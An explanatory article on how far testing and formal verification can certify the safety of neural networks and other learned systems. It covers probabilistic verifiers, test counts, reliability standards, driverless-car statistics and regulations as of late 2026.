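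Verifying a network's floating-point arithmetic takes more computation in practice than the complexity class suggests. Multiplying two 24-bit numbers by long multiplication takes about 3,000 logic gates. A collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters could therefore need up to 40 million gates for its multiplications alone, whereas a verifier for real numbers handles each weighted sum as one linear equation. The model must also fix the order of every addition, and the hardware must follow that order. Szász and colleagues suggest using fixed-point arithmetic instead, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

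### Bounding an error rate by splitting

Branch and bound can also bound an error rate. Suppose the two-unit controller's speed limit is lowered to 1.5 and its inputs are uniformly random. The controller then exceeds the limit on 9/64 of inputs, or 14.1%.

The upper line $x_1 + 2$ exceeds 1.5 on 75% of inputs, so $p$ is at most 75%. For a lower bound, each ReLU is at least as large as its input, so $v$ is at least $a + b = 2x_1$. This exceeds 1.5 on 12.5% of inputs, so $p$ is at least 12.5%. Each split replaces a loose line with an exact one and narrows the range:

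| Splits so far | $p$ is at least | $p$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 75% |
| $a$ | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| $a$, then $b$ where $a \ge 0$ | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| $a$, then $b$ in both cases | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The number of splits the verifier needs depends on how close the tolerance is to $p$. At a tolerance of 10%, it can reject the controller without splitting, and at 40% it can accept it after one split, but at 15% it must make every split. The zero-error question is easy here because the first candidate, (1, 0), gives a speed of 2 and is therefore a real unsafe input.

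A large tolerance can save work on a nearly safe system, because the verifier can stop with some cases undecided if their total probability is small. But finding a single unsafe input doesn't end the search, as it would if no error were allowed.

In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) introduced this kind of splitting for error rates. At each step, their tool picks the case with the widest range. One of its strategies then splits the unit whose sign the bounds are most likely to leave undetermined under the input distribution. The tool is sound, and it is complete for ReLU networks. They tested it on untrained networks, classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and problems from the 2025 competition. It consistently outperformed earlier tools on networks with a medium or large number of inputs.

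The guarantee depends on how the tool computes the probability of each case. A case is a region bounded by many planes, and computing its exact volume is #P-hard in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras use formulas for normally distributed inputs and allow numerical integration or random sampling for other distributions. With random sampling, the bounds hold only with high probability.

In 2025, David Boetius, Stefan Leue and Tobias Sutter published another branch-and-bound method, which splits the range of an input instead of a unit. It also returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds that tighten over time. On existing benchmarks, such as checks of whether a classifier treats two groups equally, it cut solving times from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. For an image with 3,072 colour values, even one split per value would create $2^{3072}$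 regions, so Wang and Tsiotras split units.

### Tools whose bounds are only probable

NPAQ, the 2019 tool by Baluta and colleagues, estimates the number of unsafe inputs of a binarised network by hashing. In their experiments, the estimate was within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. With a 24-hour limit per count, NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 problems, some of them with $2^{96}$ possible inputs. But it took hours on 10-by-10-pixel images, and its encoding works only for binarised networks.

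CountingProVe, which Luca Marzari and colleagues presented in 2023, works with ordinary ReLU networks. It repeatedly cuts the input region in two and keeps one part at random. After $s$ cuts, it measures the unsafe share exactly in what remains and multiplies by $2^s$ to estimate the total. The estimate is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 1/2 chance of being more than twice the true value. The lowest of seven estimates, divided by two, is therefore a valid lower bound with probability above 99%. Dividing by only 1.014 gives a tighter bound but requires about 350 estimates for the same confidence.

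To get an upper bound on the error rate, the tool finds a lower bound on the share of safe inputs and subtracts it from 1. This works poorly for small tolerances. With a divisor of 1.014, the upper bound typically can't fall below about 1.4%, even for a perfect network. To certify an error rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, the divisor must be about 1.000001, which requires about 3 million estimates. Plain random testing also needs about 3 million tests, but each is only a single run of the network.

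Marzari and colleagues' later tool, ε-ProVe (2024), looks for large safe regions. It draws random inputs from a region and checks them. If all of them are safe, it marks the region as safe; otherwise it splits the region and repeats the test on the parts. With 3,500 samples, a region in which at least 0.5% of inputs are unsafe has at most about a one in 40 million chance of passing. A marked region can still contain unsafe inputs, but they almost certainly make up less than 0.5% of it. Reducing that share to one in a million would take millions of samples per region, for the same reason as in the rule of three.

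For language models, the methods that Wu and Hilton tested return estimates of rare failure probabilities with no guaranteed bound at all.

### Whether a tolerance saved time

Researchers have run both kinds of tool on the collision-avoidance networks, which allows a direct comparison. In the 2026 competition, three exact verifiers solved all 186 zero-error problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. On the safe networks, the winner often took only about two seconds. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter did not finish within 24 hours on some of these networks. A large difference is unsurprising because counting is #P-hard.

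The competition also included a black-box tool, SobolBox, which runs a network on well-spread inputs and then searches near those that gave the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it may declare the network safe without a proof. It solved 84% of the collision-avoidance problems, taking around 66 seconds on most of them, compared with two seconds for the winner. Across the main track, SobolBox solved 559 problems and gave two wrong answers, while the winner solved 3,164.

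Random testing with a tolerance is simpler than any of these tools, but when the bounds are tight, a proof of zero error can take less time. A graphics processor that performs ten trillion multiplications per second could run a collision-avoidance network 3 billion times in about four seconds, enough for a tolerance of one in a billion. The winner's proof of zero error took about half as long. VGG-16 needs around 15.5 billion multiplications per image, so testing it on the same processor would take 77 minutes for a tolerance of one in a million and 54 days for one in a billion. The winner proved all 18 VGG-16 problems within time limits that averaged 20 minutes.

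Random testing is much faster on the problems that verifiers can't solve. The small transformers need roughly a million multiplications per image, so 3 million random tests take less than a second. The tests work just as well on the 77 problems that the winner had not solved after 100 seconds each. They would show that random noise on the image changes the classification at most one time in a million. The verifiers in the competition must determine whether any change to the image within the limits could change the classification, because an attacker would choose the change deliberately.

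## What can a safety certificate for a learned system claim?

A certificate based on tests can claim, at a stated confidence level, that one version of a system has an error rate below a stated tolerance on inputs from a stated distribution. Developers can often run enough tests for a tolerance of one error in a million uses. The strictest limits in engineering are too low for ordinary testing to confirm, so for software, regulators accept evidence about how developers built the software instead of a measured failure rate.

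### Failure rates in existing standards

Aviation authorities require that each kind of catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft, happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this limit is reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft each fly about ten hours a day for 30 years, a system that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

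IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure rates. The rates are per demand for a system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, and per hour for a system that runs continuously. The table shows the upper limit of each band and the amount of failure-free operation that supports it at 95% confidence, as calculated in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

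| Level | Failures per demand, less than | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, less than | Clean hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

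All these limits are tolerances above zero. Deciding whether a system meets one, read literally, is the threshold question, but a run of tests with no failures settles only a gap question. Because each band spans a factor of ten, a test can also allow some failures. If a supplier builds to the bottom of a band and claims only the top, it can run about twice as many tests as in the table, allow two failures, and still keep the risk of a wrong verdict below about 5% in both directions.

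In practice, these numbers rarely apply to software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation limit excludes software faults. Developers of aircraft software instead follow a standard called DO-178C, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, such as tracing code back to written requirements. IEC 61508 similarly recommends development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that it sets a failure rate for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets that rate. They know of very few cases in which a developer has demonstrated the software's failure rate to an assessor.

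A good development process is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a method has produced $n$ systems and all of them met their reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone with no other information, the probability that the next one will also meet it is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten successes, this estimate is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system misses its target. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones and that someone has confirmed the ten successes. Usually nobody has confirmed them when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

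### Three billion hours

To support a failure-rate limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 34 years on 10,000 units.

Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a requirement ten times as strict, with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a whole ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years on one unit and 114 years on 10,000 units.

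Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of use.

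Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead an observer to believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. The chance of another billion becomes even only after the observer has seen a billion hours without failure.

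Testing faster than real time can help. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their standard in 1.3 years. They didn't consider this useful for flight control, where at least ten inputs arrive every second and computers of the time could run tests only slightly faster than real time.

Modern hardware can run enough tests for small neural networks. At ten inputs per second, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour is about $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ per input, which takes about $10^{14}$ tests to check. The graphics processor in the earlier example, which could run a collision-avoidance network 3 billion times in four seconds, would need about 40 hours. Drawing the inputs is harder, because an error in the test distribution that affects only one input in a trillion could hide a failure rate 36 times the limit. The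 network must also have no memory of earlier inputs, and a program must be able to judge every output.

### Rates that testers can measure

Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers should measure software reliability where they can, because leaving it out can misdirect their work. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, so both must fail to cause an accident, while a third part can cause one by itself. The mechanical part fails with probability $10^{-2}$ and the third part with probability $10^{-5}$.

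Some analysts enter an implausibly low failure probability for the program, such as $10^{-31}$. The third part then seems to cause almost all of the risk, so engineers try to improve it. But if the evidence supports only $10^{-2}$ for the program, the two backups fail together with probability $10^{-4}$, assuming their failures are independent. That is ten times the risk from the third part, so the engineers would be working on the wrong component.

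Showing a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests. Ashmore's team built a test system that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core and spent most of its time checking the answers. A program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three single bits has about 134 million possible inputs. With 32 cores, the system could test all of them in less than four hours, which would determine whether the program has zero error without any statistics.

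Ashmore concedes that the approach won't work for every system. If the requirement is a rate per hour and the software has to run in real time, 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours of testing. Protection systems are easier to test. According to Littlewood, the one at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

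### The probability of perfection

A system with no faults never fails. An assessor with good reason to think a system may be perfect can therefore claim more than a clean test record alone would support. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed this idea in 2012, using a "probability of perfection" that the assessor bases on evidence such as a proof or a very simple design.

A proof doesn't raise this probability to 1. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one.

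Let $\theta$ be the probability, before testing, that the system is perfect, and suppose that otherwise it fails at a rate $q$. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that it is perfect is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n}.$$

Suppose the prior probability that a system is perfect is $\theta$ = 0.5, a faulty system fails each test with probability $q = 10^{-4}$, and the system passes 100,000 tests. A faulty system would pass them all with probability $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, so the probability of perfection rises to 0.99995. But if a faulty system fails only once in a billion uses, it would almost always pass all the tests, and the probability of perfection stays at 0.50.

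The assessor usually doesn't know $q$. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues proposed in 2011, avoids guessing it. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as $\theta$ = 0.5, and then uses whichever failure rate makes the conclusion worst. These are the results after 100,000 clean tests:

| Failure rate if faulty | Probability of perfection | Chance of failure on the next use |
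|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.99995 | $4.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| $1.28 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.78 | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.52 | $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.50 | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The second row is the worst case. A system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed the tests, and one with a lower rate is less likely to fail next time. Mixing several possible rates can't make the result worse. The assessor can therefore claim that the chance of failure on the next use is at most 2.8 in a million, or in general $0.28/n$ after $n$ clean tests. If $\theta$ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limit falls to $0.039/n$, about the same reduction as running seven times as many tests.

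The method also bounds the risk over a longer period. With $\theta$ = 0.5, a system that has passed 100,000 tests has at least an 83% chance of completing another 100,000 uses without failure, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no opinion. For a billion more uses, the guarantee falls to about 50%, which is the probability of perfection assumed before testing, so the tests have added almost nothing.

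For many learned systems, $\theta$ is 0. An image classifier that has already made mistakes can't be perfect at classifying images. But a simple conventional program that monitors it might be perfect. Suppose a neural network controls a press and makes a dangerous error on one demand in 10,000, while a small interlock cuts the power whenever a sensor detects a hand. If the interlock has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most

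$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}.$$

This holds even if a faulty interlock fails on every input on which the network fails. Littlewood and Rushby showed that the probability that the interlock has a fault can be multiplied by the probability that the network fails on a demand, because whether the interlock has a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes up. The assessor's estimates of the two probabilities must also not share a mistake. The failure rates of two imperfect programs can't generally be multiplied, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

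### Driverless cars

Driving is the best-measured case, because accident statistics provide a benchmark and driverless cars have covered long distances in traffic. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to support a safety claim. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

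Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers takes much longer. If the cars really have 20% fewer deaths, it takes about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving an improvement, which would take the same fleet 500 years.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. If nobody had died, that distance would rule out only rates above 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. But there had been at least two fatal crashes in which another vehicle ran into a stopped Waymo car. These count as failures if the safety property is that nobody dies in a crash involving the car, but not if it is that the car doesn't cause a death.

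Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured sooner. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). This is strong evidence that the cars were in fewer such crashes, but it doesn't show the rate of deaths, which may have different causes.

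The totals also combine many versions of the software. Littlewood recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after every fix, because a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks. Each version then drives 20 million miles, enough to rule out only rates above 15 deaths per 100 million miles. Most updates are probably much less risky than this cautious approach assumes, but there is no accepted way to measure how similar two versions are.

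Replaying old trips can partly make up for this. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre allows manufacturers to run a software version in simulation on complete logs of earlier real trips to estimate how many collisions it would have had. But the logs only show how other road users reacted to the old version, so the simulation has to predict how they would react to the new one.

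### Rules for learned systems in late 2026

Most current rules regulate the development process, and few set a numerical error rate.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval rules for driverless vehicles | In force since 2022 | No collisions in certain scenarios, a suggested fatality rate and an audited process |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | A process, with a competent human driver as the benchmark |
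| EASA rules on trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed | A process |
| ED-324/ARP6983 on machine learning in aviation | Draft | A process |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI | Published in 2024 as guidance | No requirements, only advice on methods |
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, with obligations phased in | A process, with error limits that the developer chooses |

The European Commission's driving rules combine all three kinds of requirement. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid every collision with a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. This is a zero-error requirement for a limited set of situations. For the remaining risk, a footnote suggests a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. Testing that limit at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3.4 years for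 2,000 vehicles each driving 12 hours a day. The rules also require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and an amendment by the European Commission (2026) sets out how this must cover suppliers and other partners.

The Joint Research Centre recommends that manufacturers combine the risks of all scenarios and compare the total with a threshold. It allows them, for example, to split a rare failure into several more common ones that must coincide, and to measure each separately. This requires an argument that the failures are independent, as with ARC's three one-in-a-million conditions. Under the guidance, that argument must be based on the system's architecture.

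The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the version for vehicle approval as Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, trucks and some smaller vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must argue this in a safety case, a structured document that links safety claims to evidence, and must keep monitoring the vehicles on the road.

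Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a draft, notes that the draft contained no numerical performance requirements. The draft did include the requirement that an automated car's driving "shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this requires zero error in all traffic, which no road test could confirm. But the safety case only has to show that there is no "unreasonable risk", which amounts to a tolerance of unspecified size.

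In aviation, the rules for machine learning are still proposals. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), expects evidence including representative training data, robustness tests, and monitoring after deployment. It says AI must not lower the level of safety, but it gives no error rate for a learned component. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later.

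The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE opened an earlier draft, titled "Process Standard", for comments in August 2025.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can apply to them, and a follow-up project, TS 22440, is meant to turn its guidance into requirements. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an error rate for learned systems in general. Developers of high-risk systems must test them against "probabilistic thresholds" that the developers choose in advance, and must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. For aircraft and vehicles, the Act applies mainly through those industries' own rules.

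### What the certificate must state

Suppose a factory replaces the press's hand sensor with a camera and a neural network. A certificate based on 3 million random tests with no unsafe result could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The press never moves while any part of a hand is under it |
| Input distribution | Independent random frames from this factory's cameras, March to May 2026 |
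| Tolerance | One unsafe frame in a million |
| Gap | A perfect system always passes, and one with an error rate of one in a million or more should fail |
| Confidence | 95%: a system that should fail has at most a 5% chance of passing |
| Version | These weights, this program, and this camera and processor |

**Property.** Labellers have to decide for each of the 3 million frames whether a hand was there and whether the press would have moved. Ladkin and Littlewood require that testers detect every failure. If the labellers miss half of the failures, the tolerance that the tests support is twice as large.

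The frames must be independent and come from the same distribution as future inputs. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 3 million frames in 83 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than 3 million independent tests. Ladkin and Littlewood show how the distribution can change. They describe software that stops doing its safety job when a certain combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. Its operating records normally leave this mode out. If a new customer's equipment sometimes produces that combination, the software will fail there despite a perfect record.

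The relevant inputs may include some that the developer doesn't know about. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. A certificate based on random tests gives no guarantee for inputs that an attacker chooses unless it also limits how far the attacker can change the distribution.

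**Tolerance.** A tolerance's unit matters as much as its number. At ten frames a second, an error rate of one unsafe frame in a million produces one unsafe frame every 28 hours on average. To meet a limit of $10^{-7}$ unsafe frames per hour, the system would need an error rate of about $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ per frame.

If a certificate doesn't state the gap, a buyer can't tell how the test treats systems that are good but not perfect. For example, a network that makes an error on one frame in 10 million has a 26% chance of failing this test.

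The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that this particular network is within the tolerance. An assessor who states that probability must also state the prior beliefs behind it. The certificate should also include the number of earlier versions that failed, because repeated attempts weaken the guarantee.

A safety certificate covers one version of a system, because retraining the network or replacing the camera creates a new system that needs its own evidence. The European Commission's driving rules already require an identification number that links a vehicle's software to its approval.

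If the certificate is based on a proof, the tolerance is zero and there is no gap. The certificate must state the exact set of inputs the proof covers instead of an input distribution, name the program that checked the proof, and specify whether the proof applies to exact real numbers or to the arithmetic of the deployed hardware. For the camera, such a proof might show that the network's output stays the same when each pixel changes slightly, but it could not cover the property about hands, which has no mathematical definition that a verifier could use.
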